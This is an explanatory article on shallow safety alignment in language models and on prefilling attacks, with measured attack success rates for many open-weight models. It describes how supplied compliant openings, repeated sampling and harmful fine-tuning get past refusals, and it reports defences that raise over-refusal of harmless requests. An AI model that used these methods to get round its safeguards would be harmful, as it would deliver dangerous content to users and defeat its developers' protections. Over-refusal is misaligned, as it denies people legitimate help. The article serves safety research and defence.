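# Safety failures that appear partway through a language model's response

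## How a response is written, and what can be read before it starts

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. A chat assistant uses such a model to write its answer one small piece at a time, adding each piece to the text from which the model computes the next. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but whether an answer is safe can still depend on what happens after the model has read the request. Someone other than the model may write the first words of the answer, a random draw may pick an unusual first word, or the answer may start harmlessly and turn harmful partway through. A check of the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, finishes before any of this happens.

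### Decoding, one token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the text "so long and thanks for" as their example. A model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next token and "the" 0.33, and leave very little for "of". The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Once "all" has been added, "the" has a probability of 0.77. This whole loop is called decoding.

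Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ for the tokens of the response. The probability of the whole response is then a product of one factor per token:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t \mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

In the toy example, the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) likewise defines a language model as a probability measure on sequences, determined by its one-step distributions. The condition to the right of the bar lists only the earlier tokens, not their origin. So if a person types a token into the response, the model computes the same next-token distribution as if it had drawn that token itself.

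The probabilities come from raw scores, called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, so that they add up to one. Before that step the software can divide every score $z_v$ by a number $\tau$, the temperature:

$$P(v)=\frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/\tau)}$$

The textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* gives an example of this with four candidate words. The most likely word has probability 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and 0.95 at temperature 0.1. At temperature 10 its probability falls to 0.27, close to an even draw among the four. As the temperature approaches zero, decoding becomes greedy, meaning the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should always get the same response. Greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, so most systems sample instead,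 and two runs on the same prompt can diverge at any token.

On harmful requests, one token is usually far more likely than any other to come first. *SDialog* (2025), which presents a toolkit for building and studying dialogue systems, reports these probabilities for Llama-3 8B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. Averaged over a set of harmful requests, the probability that the first token was "I", as in "I cannot", was 0.95. On harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", with a probability of only 0.26. The remaining 0.05 on harmful requests can't be read as the chance of a harmful answer, because a refusal can also start with "Sorry" and a compliant answer can start with "I".

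All this applies to models that write from left to right, the most common kind. Diffusion models instead turn noise into a finished output over many steps. They have no first token on which everything later depends, and they raise separate questions.

### The state at the last prompt token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token position has its own vector of activations, which contains several thousand numbers in a mid-sized model. Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, and part of that output comes from other positions through a mechanism called attention. In a left-to-right model, attention at each position can use only that token and the ones before it (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, chapter on transformers).

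The vectors over the prompt therefore depend only on the prompt, and nothing in the response can change them, whoever wrote it. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026), a study of responses in which an outsider supplies the opening, describes the state at the last prompt token as "bit-for-bit identical" with and without the supplied words. Any experiment would have found this, because the architecture guarantees it.

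Researchers usually read the state at the last prompt token because it can draw on the whole prompt and the model computes its first response token from that position. Chat software wraps a request in a template of marker tokens that signal the start of the assistant's turn, so "last prompt token" can mean the last token of the request or of the template. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, read both because earlier work had found the request's harmfulness at the end of the request and the model's upcoming refusal at the end of the template.

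The usual reading instrument is a linear probe. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, sets out the recipe. One picks a layer, runs the model on a few hundred prompts with known labels, "harmful" or "harmless", and records the vector $h$ for each. After putting every coordinate on a common scale, one fits a logistic regression, which finds a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the score

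$$s = w\cdot h + b$$

comes out high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. A new prompt then costs one multiplication, and the probe raises a flag if the score passes a chosen threshold. Only movement along $w$ counts; the vector can shift in any perpendicular direction without changing the score.

Cao and colleagues fitted their probes on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests and tested them on another 288 of each. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. The area was at least 0.998 on eight chat models before any further training. Such results depend on the test set. Tsatsos's probes, for example, flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. A good score also shows only that the vector carries the information, not that the model uses it.

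A prompt probe is a probe of this kind that reads the vectors at the prompt's positions. A response probe works the same way but reads the vectors at the response's positions, while the model is writing.

### A worked example

Suppose that a harmful request gets a refusing opening, such as "I cannot", with probability 0.99, and that the response then stays harmless. With probability 0.01 it gets some other opening, and any other opening leads to harm with probability 0.9. In ordinary use,

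$$P(\text{harm}) = 0.99\times 0 + 0.01\times 0.9 = 0.009,$$

so 0.9% of sampled responses are harmful. Now let someone force a non-refusing opening. The first draw no longer takes place, the factor 0.01 drops out, and harm follows in 90% of responses.

Forcing the opening raises the rate of harm a hundredfold, but the state at the last prompt token is the same with or without it, so any prompt probe gives both cases the same score. For a probe trained to predict harm under ordinary sampling, the best possible prediction is 0.009, which is far too low when the opening is forced. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests flags this one every time, including the 99 runs in 100 where the model would have refused anyway. That may be enough for blocking the request, but it doesn't identify which responses go wrong.

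Temperature has a similar effect, because it acts on the token scores after the layers have computed them. If the two openings are single tokens with odds of 99 to 1, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds to 9,801 to 1, and a temperature of 2 takes their square root, about 10 to 1. If the probability of harm after the rarer opening stays at 0.9, the rate of harm rises from 0.009% at temperature 0.5 to about 8% at temperature 2, while the probe's score stays the same.

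The example makes two simplifications that make the model look safer. Real responses can turn harmful after a refusing opening, and an outsider can pick an opening that works better than the average one the model would have drawn. The example's 90% is plausible, at least for a small model. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters, Kwon found that a short affirmative opening cut refusals from 100 to 3 on a set of 100 harmful requests. About 94% of the other 97 responses contained coherent harmful content, or about 91 of the 100. On a scale from 0 to 1, the prompt probe's average score was 0.975 for the requests the model complied with and 0.055 for benign ones.

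### Attack success rate

The usual measure of such failures is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful response, given a stated judge and number of tries. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) use this term only for runs under attack. They call the share of harmful requests that get a harmful response without an attack the harmfulness rate. In the example, the harmfulness rate is 0.9% and the attack success rate is 90%, both for a single try.

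The number of tries can outweigh every other influence on an attack's measured success rate. If one try succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ independent tries succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a 1% chance becomes 98% over 392 tries. They took the figure of 392 from a published study that compared the best of 392 responses per request for one attack (a success rate of 0.89) with a single response for its rival (0.31).

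Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, gave the attack and the baseline the same number of tries. They tested 23 kinds of supplied opening in five variants each, making 115 tries per request, and compared these with 115 ordinary samples that had no supplied opening. This matters because, in the worked example, 115 ordinary samples would produce at least one harmful response 65% of the time.

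Then there is the judge, nowadays usually another language model. Struppek and colleagues used two and counted a success only if both rated the response at 0.8 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Judges make mistakes, and the mistakes weigh most where harm is rare. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the true rate, TPR the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Take a judge that catches 90% and wrongly flags 2%. It would measure the forced openings at 81% instead of 90%, which is tolerable. It would measure ordinary sampling at 2.8% instead of 0.9%, three times the truth, and most of the responses it flagged would be harmless. Failures that arise by chance in ordinary use are thus much harder to count than failures under attack.

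### Four cases

The onset of a safety failure is the first point at which the text written so far counts as unsafe. Researchers who build filters for streaming text locate it by labeling individual tokens. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) introduced a dataset of 29,000 prompts and responses with a harm label on each token. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), human annotators marked the unsafe tokens in 300 responses, and the first marked token served as the onset. Those 300 came from responses whose unsafe parts were easy to locate, and the onset would be harder to identify in many others.

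In prefilling, someone else writes the first $k$ tokens of the response and the model continues from them. The first $k$ factors in the product formula then no longer describe sampled tokens, and sampling starts at token $k+1$. The prompt is unchanged, and an improbable opening does not mean that the model made an improbable choice.

A model can produce an unlucky opening without an outsider supplying it, when random sampling picks one of the less likely first tokens and the model continues from there. Qi and colleagues treat supplied openings and repeated random sampling as two ways past the same obstacle, a short run of refusal tokens at the start. The best evidence that chance matters comes from repeated runs. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four chat models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, twenty times each, at four temperatures and with five seeds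 (the numbers that start the random draws). A judge model labelled each response a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests.

That rate does not measure how often an unlucky opening changed the outcome, because even with greedy decoding the label changed for 5% to 12% of requests, through numerical noise in the hardware and inconsistency in the judge. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable group, and a changed label does not show at which token two responses diverged. Some models also write a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before the final answer, and chance variation in that text can also affect whether they refuse. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, sampled several chains of thought for each prompt and found that refusal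 varied much less when they held the reasoning fixed.

Late onset means that harm begins after a substantial safe stretch of the same response, which can even be a refusal. *Kelp* (2025), which presents another streaming filter, reports that a language model asked to find the first harmful word placed it among the first ten positions in only 1.25% of samples. This is weaker evidence for late onset than it looks, because a polite sentence agreeing to help can fill the first ten positions of a response that was heading for harm from its first word.

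Mid-response drift is a gradual move from safe to unsafe content, with no new input from the user. It overlaps with late onset, because a drifting response usually becomes unsafe late. But a response can also turn unsafe abruptly, from one sentence to the next, which makes the onset easy to mark. In a drifting response, each sentence is only slightly worse than the one before, so two careful annotators may mark the onset in quite different places.

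Drift over many turns of a conversation differs from drift within a single response because a prompt probe can read the model's state again at each turn. Each user message creates a longer prompt that includes the model's earlier answers, so the state at the last prompt token changes.

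## Shallow safety alignment: training that changes mostly the first tokens

The worked example assumed that the first words of a response largely determine whether it becomes harmful. In 2024, Qi and colleagues argued that this is close to true of real chat models because of how developers train them. A developer starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and trains it further to answer as an assistant and refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues call safety alignment shallow if this further training changes the base model's token probabilities mainly over the first few response tokens, just enough to produce a basic refusal. They call it deep if the model can return to a refusal after a harmful start.

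These two definitions aren't exact opposites, because one concerns where training changed the probabilities and the other concerns what the model does. Training could change a model's late tokens a great deal, for instance in style, without making the model any better at stopping.

### Measuring the change at each token

To locate the change, one gives the trained model and its base model the same prompt and the same partial response, and compares their probabilities for the next token. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At position $t$, with $y_{<t}$ standing for the response tokens before it, the divergence is

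$$D_t=\sum_{v}P_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{P_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{P_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. $D_t$ is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as the aligned model favours tokens that the base model finds unlikely. Suppose the aligned model opens with a refusal token 95% of the time and the base model 10% of the time, and lump all other tokens together. Then $D_1$ is about 2.0, using natural logarithms. If at position 20 the two models give some token 60% and 55%, $D_{20}$ is about 0.005.

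The result depends on the text used for the comparison. Qi and colleagues used harmful answers, which they generated by giving each of the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark, to a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. $D_{20}$ therefore compares two models that have both been given the first 19 tokens of a harmful answer. If their predictions agree at that point, safety training has done little to change how the aligned model continues a harmful answer.

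In both model families studied, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

### The evidence from Llama-2 and Gemma

The chat versions of these models refused with stock phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to the 330 requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began 96.7% of its responses with "I am unable".

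Qi and colleagues then made the base models, which had no safety training, begin their responses with such phrases. Without a required opening, the Llama-2 base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests, as judged by GPT-4. When its response had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The shorter opening "I apologize" left about 14% of responses harmful for both models, presumably because an apology is a weaker commitment to refusing than "I cannot".

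So the base models could already continue a refusal once it had started. In ordinary text, people who say they can't do something rarely go on to do it. Safety training could therefore get most of its measured benefit by making a few opening words more likely. The experiment shows that this shortcut exists, and the divergence curves are evidence that training mostly changed those opening words.

The product formula for a response makes the consequence plain. Let $h$ be a harmful response and $h_1$ its first token. Then

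$$P(h\mid x)=P(h_1\mid x)\times P(h_2,h_3,\dots\mid x,h_1)$$

In the extreme case that Qi and colleagues describe, training sets the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The model then never produces the harmful response in ordinary use, but always produces it once the first token is in place.

An ordinary safety test can miss the problem. The model in the worked example had a 1% chance of producing any non-refusing opening and a 90% chance of responding harmfully after one. A second model with chances of 50% and 1.8% would produce the same 0.9% of harmful responses, so a test that counts harmful answers can't tell the two models apart. After a forced opening, though, the second model would be harmful only 1.8% of the time.

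### How quickly fine-tuning undoes it

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Researchers already knew that a little fine-tuning on harmful examples could undo a model's safety training, and Qi and colleagues looked at which tokens it changed. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 pairs of a harmful request and a harmful answer. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

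The training loss for a token is minus the logarithm of its probability. An aligned model gives the first words of a harmful answer a tiny probability, so their loss is high. For example, a probability of 0.001 gives a loss of 6.9, compared with 0.7 for a probability of 0.5. Later words are much more predictable once the answer has begun. The gradient, which sets the direction and size of the change to the weights, was therefore much larger for the early tokens, and the model's probabilities changed most there.

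Another run supports this reading. The researchers added a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities, strong over the first five tokens and weak after that. The penalty reduced the attack success rate after fine-tuning on harmful examples from 88.9% to 4.6% on Llama-2 and from 81.6% to 1.9% on Gemma. The penalty also helped when the data was harmless. Fine-tuning Llama-2 to summarise dialogues raised its rate of harmful responses to 23.4% without the penalty but only to 3.2% with it, and the summaries were nearly as good.

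Protecting the first five tokens preserves the refusing opening, though, and that was enough to pass these tests. A model protected this way probably still depends on its opening as much as before. There may also be other reasons why fine-tuning is so destructive. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) sorts the existing explanations into those based on the geometry of gradients and those based on a shift in the model's outputs. The early-token explanation is about outputs and doesn't rule out a geometric cause.

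### Why training changes the opening most

Qi and colleagues attribute shallow alignment to training that contains almost no examples of a refusal after a harmful start. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers written by people, and nobody naturally writes half a harmful answer and then refuses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own responses, and training makes highly scored ones more likely. Once the model opens nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful start, so training almost never penalizes it for continuing one.

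This explanation doesn't fully cover a third common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. If the rejected response is a harmful answer, the loss also lowers the probability of its later tokens, given the harmful ones before them, so something else must keep those later tokens from changing much. Part of the reason may be the data. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by a different group (Qi, Qiu and colleagues), found that the signal separating preferred from rejected responses is often in the early tokens.

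**Gradient concentration.** Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, looked for the cause in the training of left-to-right models as such. The loss is a sum of one term per token, and they measure the strength of the training signal at position $t$ by the size of that term's gradient, $\lVert\nabla_\theta \log P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\rVert$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Their argument has these steps:

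1. An early token depends on a short context, so its training signal passes through a shorter chain of computations and stays strong. A late token's signal gets diluted in attention over a long context.
2. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so whatever affects them receives gradient from many terms of the loss. A late token contributes only to its own term.
3. Late positions therefore learn less from safety training and keep more of the base model's preferences.

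This argument is informal and has no theorem, so there are no stated assumptions to check. Its second step has a gap, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. The argument also applies to any training on any text, but if models learned little from late tokens just because they are late, it would be hard to explain how models learn to write long programs that work.

On Llama-3.1-8B, Bach and colleagues found that the divergence between the base and aligned models fell from about 1.8 at the start of the response to about 0.5 within twenty tokens. They also treated "base-favored" tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does, as a sign of unfinished safety training. In harmful contexts they counted about 45 of these tokens at the first positions and 35 after the fifteenth, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts.

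That count is hard to interpret. Both models' probabilities sum to one, so some tokens must be base-favored wherever the models differ. By this measure, training also looks less complete at early positions than at late ones, which is the opposite of the claim. The researchers attribute the higher early count to competition between the two models. Some of the differences may be unrelated to safety, because the most frequent base-favored tokens were an end-of-text marker, brackets and line breaks, and the comparison paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model.

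**The harm horizon.** Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives the gradient account a mathematical form, and in doing so changes the cause. Let $\text{Harm}(y)$ be a score between 0 and 1 for a complete response. After $t$ tokens, the expected final score is

$$h_t=\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y)\mid y_1,\dots,y_t]$$

where the average runs over the ways the model might finish the response. Each new token can raise or lower this expectation, and the average squared change, $I_t=\mathbb{E}[(h_t-h_{t-1})^2]$, is the "harm information" at position $t$. Added up over all positions, it equals the total variance of the harm score.

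Young then proves that position $t$ contributes

$$G_t=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\big]$$

to the gradient of expected harm. In words, training changes a token's probability to the extent that choosing this token over another changes the expected harm. If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and training has nothing to act on. The harm horizon is the smallest $k$ such that the first $k$ tokens fix the harm score completely. Beyond it the gradient of expected harm is exactly zero. Where the early tokens only nearly fix the score, the size of a position's contribution is at most a constant times $\sqrt{I_t}$.

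Suppose that early in training a refusing opening has a probability of 0.5 and never leads to harm, while any other opening leads to harm with probability 0.9. The harm score then has a variance of 0.2475, of which 0.2025 (82%) comes from the opening and 0.045 from later tokens. Once training has raised the chance of a refusal to 0.99, the variance from later tokens falls to 0.0009, a fiftieth of its earlier value. So as the model gets better at refusing, it can learn less about what to do when it hasn't refused, as Qi and colleagues suggested for RLHF.

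The zero-gradient theorem assumes that the harm score for whole responses is fixed and known, that training uses the average of that score over the model's own responses, and that early tokens determine the score exactly. Another theorem bounds the divergence from the base model at each position to at most the order of $I_t$. It also assumes that the training pressure against harm is weak and that each position has separate parameters. Transformers share parameters across positions, and Young shows in an appendix that training can then change late tokens too, but only in ways uncorrelated with harm.

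Young concludes that shallow alignment is the optimal solution to the usual objective, so neither more data nor better optimization would deepen it. This holds only to the extent that the first tokens determine whether a response is harmful. They didn't fully determine it in the Llama-2 base model, where 14% of responses that began with "I apologize" still turned out harmful. If a model sometimes turns harmful late in a response, those late tokens also affect whether the response is harmful, and training can act on them, provided that such responses appear in training and are scored as harmful.

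**Autoregressive consistency.** In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) start from how predictable a response is once part of it has been written. They call a base model autoregressively consistent on a set of responses if, for any small $\varepsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ after which the model always gives the actual next token a probability above $1-\varepsilon$. Their derivation assumes this holds for harmful requests paired with either a refusal or a harmful answer.

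1. When one token's probability is close to 1, small changes in the logits barely move it. With only two possible tokens the sensitivity is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p=0.99$. In general, the matrix of these sensitivities has a squared norm below $2\varepsilon$.
2. Suppose also that the logits respond to changes in the weights at a rate of at most $C$. Then the gradient of the next-token probabilities after $t_c$ is below $C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$.
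3. In supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the gradient of the loss is a sum of such terms, so at the start of training it comes mainly from tokens up to $t_c$.
4. The first update therefore barely touches the late tokens, which remain predictable, and the same reasoning applies to the next update. After a fixed number of steps the late probabilities are still close to the base model's.

The last step of the proof requires limits on the second derivative of the late probabilities and on the gradient of the loss, and a step size small enough for the number of training steps. The theorem therefore concerns a model whose weights change little during training.

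That condition is restrictive. Suppose the theorem must guarantee that the late probabilities move by no more than 0.01, and that the bound $C$ also holds for the early tokens. The weights can then move so little that no first-token probability could change by more than about 0.14, which is far too little to turn a model that usually complies into one that usually refuses. The theorem therefore describes the start of safety training better than its end, unless early tokens respond to the weights much more strongly than late ones.

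The central assumption also holds only loosely. On Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, Lyu and colleagues found that the average probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first positions, for both refusals and harmful answers, but levelled off at around 0.5. They present this as support for a "soft" version of the assumption. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, however, the bound in step 1 is 1, which any token probabilities satisfy. The data support only the weaker claim that later tokens tend to be more predictable and so leave less for training to correct.

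### Where the explanations differ

Bach and colleagues argue that a model learns little from a later token because of its position in the response. Young argues that it learns little because earlier tokens have already determined the response's harm, and Lyu and colleagues because the base model already predicts the token. These explanations differ for a refusal placed after twenty tokens of a harmful answer. Bach and colleagues' explanation implies a weak training signal because the refusal comes late, while Lyu and colleagues' implies a strong one because the base model gives the refusal a very low probability. On Young's analysis, the ordinary objective almost never produces such an example, but an added term that rewards recovery would supply the missing signal. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on examples of this kind and raised the divergence at later tokens, so lateness alone can't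 stop a model from learning.

Young's account and that of Lyu and colleagues are easier to reconcile because they describe different kinds of training. Young analyses a score averaged over the model's own responses, while Lyu and colleagues analyse imitation of fixed examples and comparison between them. The two accounts would differ on late tokens that are hard to predict but do not affect harm, such as the wording of a harmless alternative offered after a refusal. Imitation would change those tokens, but training on a harm score alone would not be expected to. Since developers usually combine several methods, both mechanisms could operate in the same model.

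### Is deciding early a fault?

Early tokens can also determine features of a response other than its safety. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) shows that language models and diffusion models can both settle important features of an output within narrow "critical windows" of the generation process. Its theory makes no assumptions about the distribution the model has learned. In language models, these windows often coincided with mistakes on mathematics and reasoning problems. If a developer trained a model to answer in French, one would likewise expect most of the change to fall on the first word, because a base model that has written "Je" will already tend to continue in French.

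A model should also refuse a clearly harmful request from the start. The problem is that it rarely recovers if it doesn't. Suppose that, in the worked example, training cut the chance of harm after a non-refusing opening from 90% to 5% but left the opening unchanged. Harm in ordinary use would fall to 0.05% of responses. The model would still decide at the first token in almost every case, but it would usually recover from a wrong decision.

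A refusal, by contrast, should be hard to overturn. A model's tendency to continue as it began is therefore useful after a refusal, although it is harmful when the response starts badly. But this tendency doesn't reliably protect a refusal, since Lyu and colleagues could redirect one that was already well under way by inserting a short harmful passage. Young also notes that finishing a response and adding context may sometimes be better than refusing in the middle.

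*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for early decisions. In its defence against attacks spread over several turns of conversation, the model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a line with an explicit decision to comply or refuse, and only then its reply. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards only a correct decision label, as long as some reply follows. Averaged over five safety benchmarks, the share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 46.1% to 93.4% on Qwen3-8B. On one test, the Llama model also refused 20.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 10.0%.

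Most of the safety improvement came from the decision line. When Ma and colleagues removed it and kept the assessment, safety fell on every benchmark, and on human-written attacks it fell below the original model's. When they forced the label to "refuse", every reply was safe, even before any training.

But overwriting the label could make responses either safer or less safe. Someone who can write into the model's response could presumably supply the wrong decision, just as they could supply a compliant opening, although training made the reply somewhat more resistant to this. The tests replayed fixed attack scripts, with no attacker who adapted to the defence. An explicit decision with some thought before it makes the early choice better and easier to check, but doesn't by itself let the model recover from a wrong choice.

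### Measurements on newer models

Llama-2 and Gemma-7B are old models. The several newer measurements, mostly on models of about 8 billion parameters, don't all show the same curve.

Qwen3-8B, released in 2025, seems no better protected after its first words than the older models, since Bach and colleagues obtained harmful responses to 96% of requests by supplying the opening of the response. In the experiment of Ma and colleagues, the change from training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded during the reply. The change is still concentrated, but no longer in the first few tokens.

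With *SAVeR²* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, the divergence between the trained model and its base instead stayed high throughout the response on safety data, and stayed low on general data. The researchers interpret this as a sign of deep alignment. They may be right, since training a model to reason about safety should change much more text than training it to say "I cannot".

However, a high curve isn't enough to establish that. Ma and colleagues also compared two copies of the same untrained model, one with their instructions to assess and decide and one without. The divergence was high from the first token and stayed high throughout, although the weights were identical, so a different response format is enough to produce this pattern. Young's analysis of shared parameters also implies that predictions for late tokens can change for reasons unrelated to harm. Young therefore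 proposes measuring both the divergence and how likely the model is to start refusing at various points in a harmful response.

It is too early to extend this diagnosis to all current models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, considers the related claim that safety training changes a model's outputs without fully changing its internal representations, and treats it as a hypothesis about particular models and interventions. Outsiders can't compare the leading commercial models with their base models token by token, because this requires token probabilities from both and the companies don't publish the base models. They can sometimes supply the first words of a response and check whether the model returns to a safe answer.

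## Prefilling: when the opening is supplied from outside

The most direct way to find out whether a model recovers from a bad start is to write the start for it. In prefilling, someone other than the model chooses the tokens $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_k$, and the model draws the next one from

$$P(y_{k+1}\mid x,\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_k)$$

and then continues as usual. The formula contains nothing about how likely the model was to write that opening itself. An attacker can ignore this, but it matters when researchers use prefilling to learn how a model behaves.

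### An ordinary feature for developers

Prefilling has many harmless uses. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older guide for developers using its Claude models, suggests supplying a single opening brace so that the model skips its introductory sentence and starts writing JSON, a data format that other programs can read. The guide also suggests opening with a character's name in brackets to help the model stay in character during role play. In each case, the response continues immediately from the developer's text, as Anthropic explains in its programming interface reference.

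Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists more uses, such as resuming an interrupted response, repeating important context in a long conversation, and avoiding unnecessary refusals. The last of these works the same way as an attack, because the developer writes past the point where the model would have refused.

According to Struppek and colleagues, Vega and colleagues first showed in 2023 that simple supplied openings worked on early open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Later researchers tried fine-tuning as a defence, had language models write better openings, or combined a supplied opening with optimised text in the prompt. Most tested only a few models and openings. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026), for example, studied one kind of opening on three models that were small or outdated.

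### Fifty open-weight models

Struppek and colleagues tested 50 models from six developers. Their main test set has 179 clearly harmful requests, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The two judge models received only the request and the text the tested model added, so the supplied words could not count as harmful content.

The study tested 23 kinds of opening, with five variants of each, and reports two success rates. The best-strategy rate is the highest rate for any one kind, counting a request as a success if any of that kind's five variants worked. The any-strategy rate counts a request as a success if any of the 115 openings worked. As a baseline for five tries, the researchers split the 115 ordinary responses to each request into 23 groups of five and used the group with the highest success rate.

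For seven of the larger models, the rates in percent were:

| Model | No opening, 5 tries | Best strategy, 5 tries | No opening, 115 tries | Any strategy, 115 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (0528 version) | 53.6 | 96.1 | 83.2 | 99.4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8 | 91.6 | 8.9 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 23.5 | 91.1 | 67.0 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6 | 87.2 | 7.3 | 97.2 |
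| GLM-4.7 | 15.6 | 73.7 | 16.2 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6 | 32.4 | 0.6 | 75.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, opening in the reasoning | 0.6 | 17.3 | 0.6 | 25.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning left empty | 14.5 | 90.5 | 29.6 | 100 |

The effect was largest on models that otherwise refused. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking gave a harmful response to 8.9% of requests in 115 ordinary tries, but to 91.6% in five tries with the most effective kind of opening. A supplied opening was much less necessary for DeepSeek-R1, which already gave harmful responses to 83.2% of requests under ordinary sampling. On a second set of 313 requests, which also covers subjects such as disinformation and hate, the share of requests for which at least one kind of opening worked was similar, at 96.5% for Kimi-K2-Thinking and 79.6% for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

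All 50 models were vulnerable, but this is less striking because 13 of them were base models, which have no safety training to get around. The base version of Qwen3-8B gave a harmful response to 97.2% of requests within 115 tries without any supplied opening. Some chat models were almost as vulnerable without one. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, supplied openings raised the 115-try rate only from 93.3% to 98.3%.

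The kind of opening also mattered a great deal. Averaged over six recent models, a generic agreement to help produced a detailed harmful answer within five tries for 19.6% of requests, an agreement that named the task did so for 47.1%, and the most effective kind of opening for 73.7%. In Kwon's 1.5-billion-parameter model, by contrast, a short affirmative opening removed nearly all refusals. The requests and judges differed, but the first few words seem to matter less in these newer models than in older or smaller ones.

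### What one try achieves

Even the best-strategy rate counts a request as a success if any of five tries produces a harmful response. If this happens on a share $S$ of requests, the share of single responses that are harmful is between $S/5$, if only one try works on each of those requests, and $S$, if all five do. The single-try rate for the best kind of opening is therefore between 6.5% and 32.4% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, and between 18.3% and 91.6% for Kimi-K2-Thinking.

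With 115 tries, the range becomes too wide to be of much use. Qwen3-Next Thinking's any-strategy rate of 75.4% would be possible even if only 0.7% of the individual responses were harmful.

The any-strategy rate is a fair estimate of what a persistent attacker could get, since someone with a downloaded model can make 115 tries. It may be slightly too high, because the attacker would have to recognise the useful answer among the failures, which the judges did in the study. Struppek and colleagues also didn't check whether the harmful answers were factually correct. The single-try rate is the relevant measure of what a model does after one unlucky opening, and it may be far lower than any rate in the table.

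### Model size and reasoning

Larger models were generally no safer on the any-strategy measure. Among the Llama 3 chat models, the rate was 96.6% at 1 billion parameters and 97.2% at 405 billion. The largest model refused more often when nobody supplied an opening. Over 115 ordinary tries, it responded harmfully to 67.0% of requests, compared with 88.8% for the smallest. In the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family, larger models did worse, with rates of 69.8% at 4 billion parameters, 77.7% at 30 billion and 84.4% at 235 billion.

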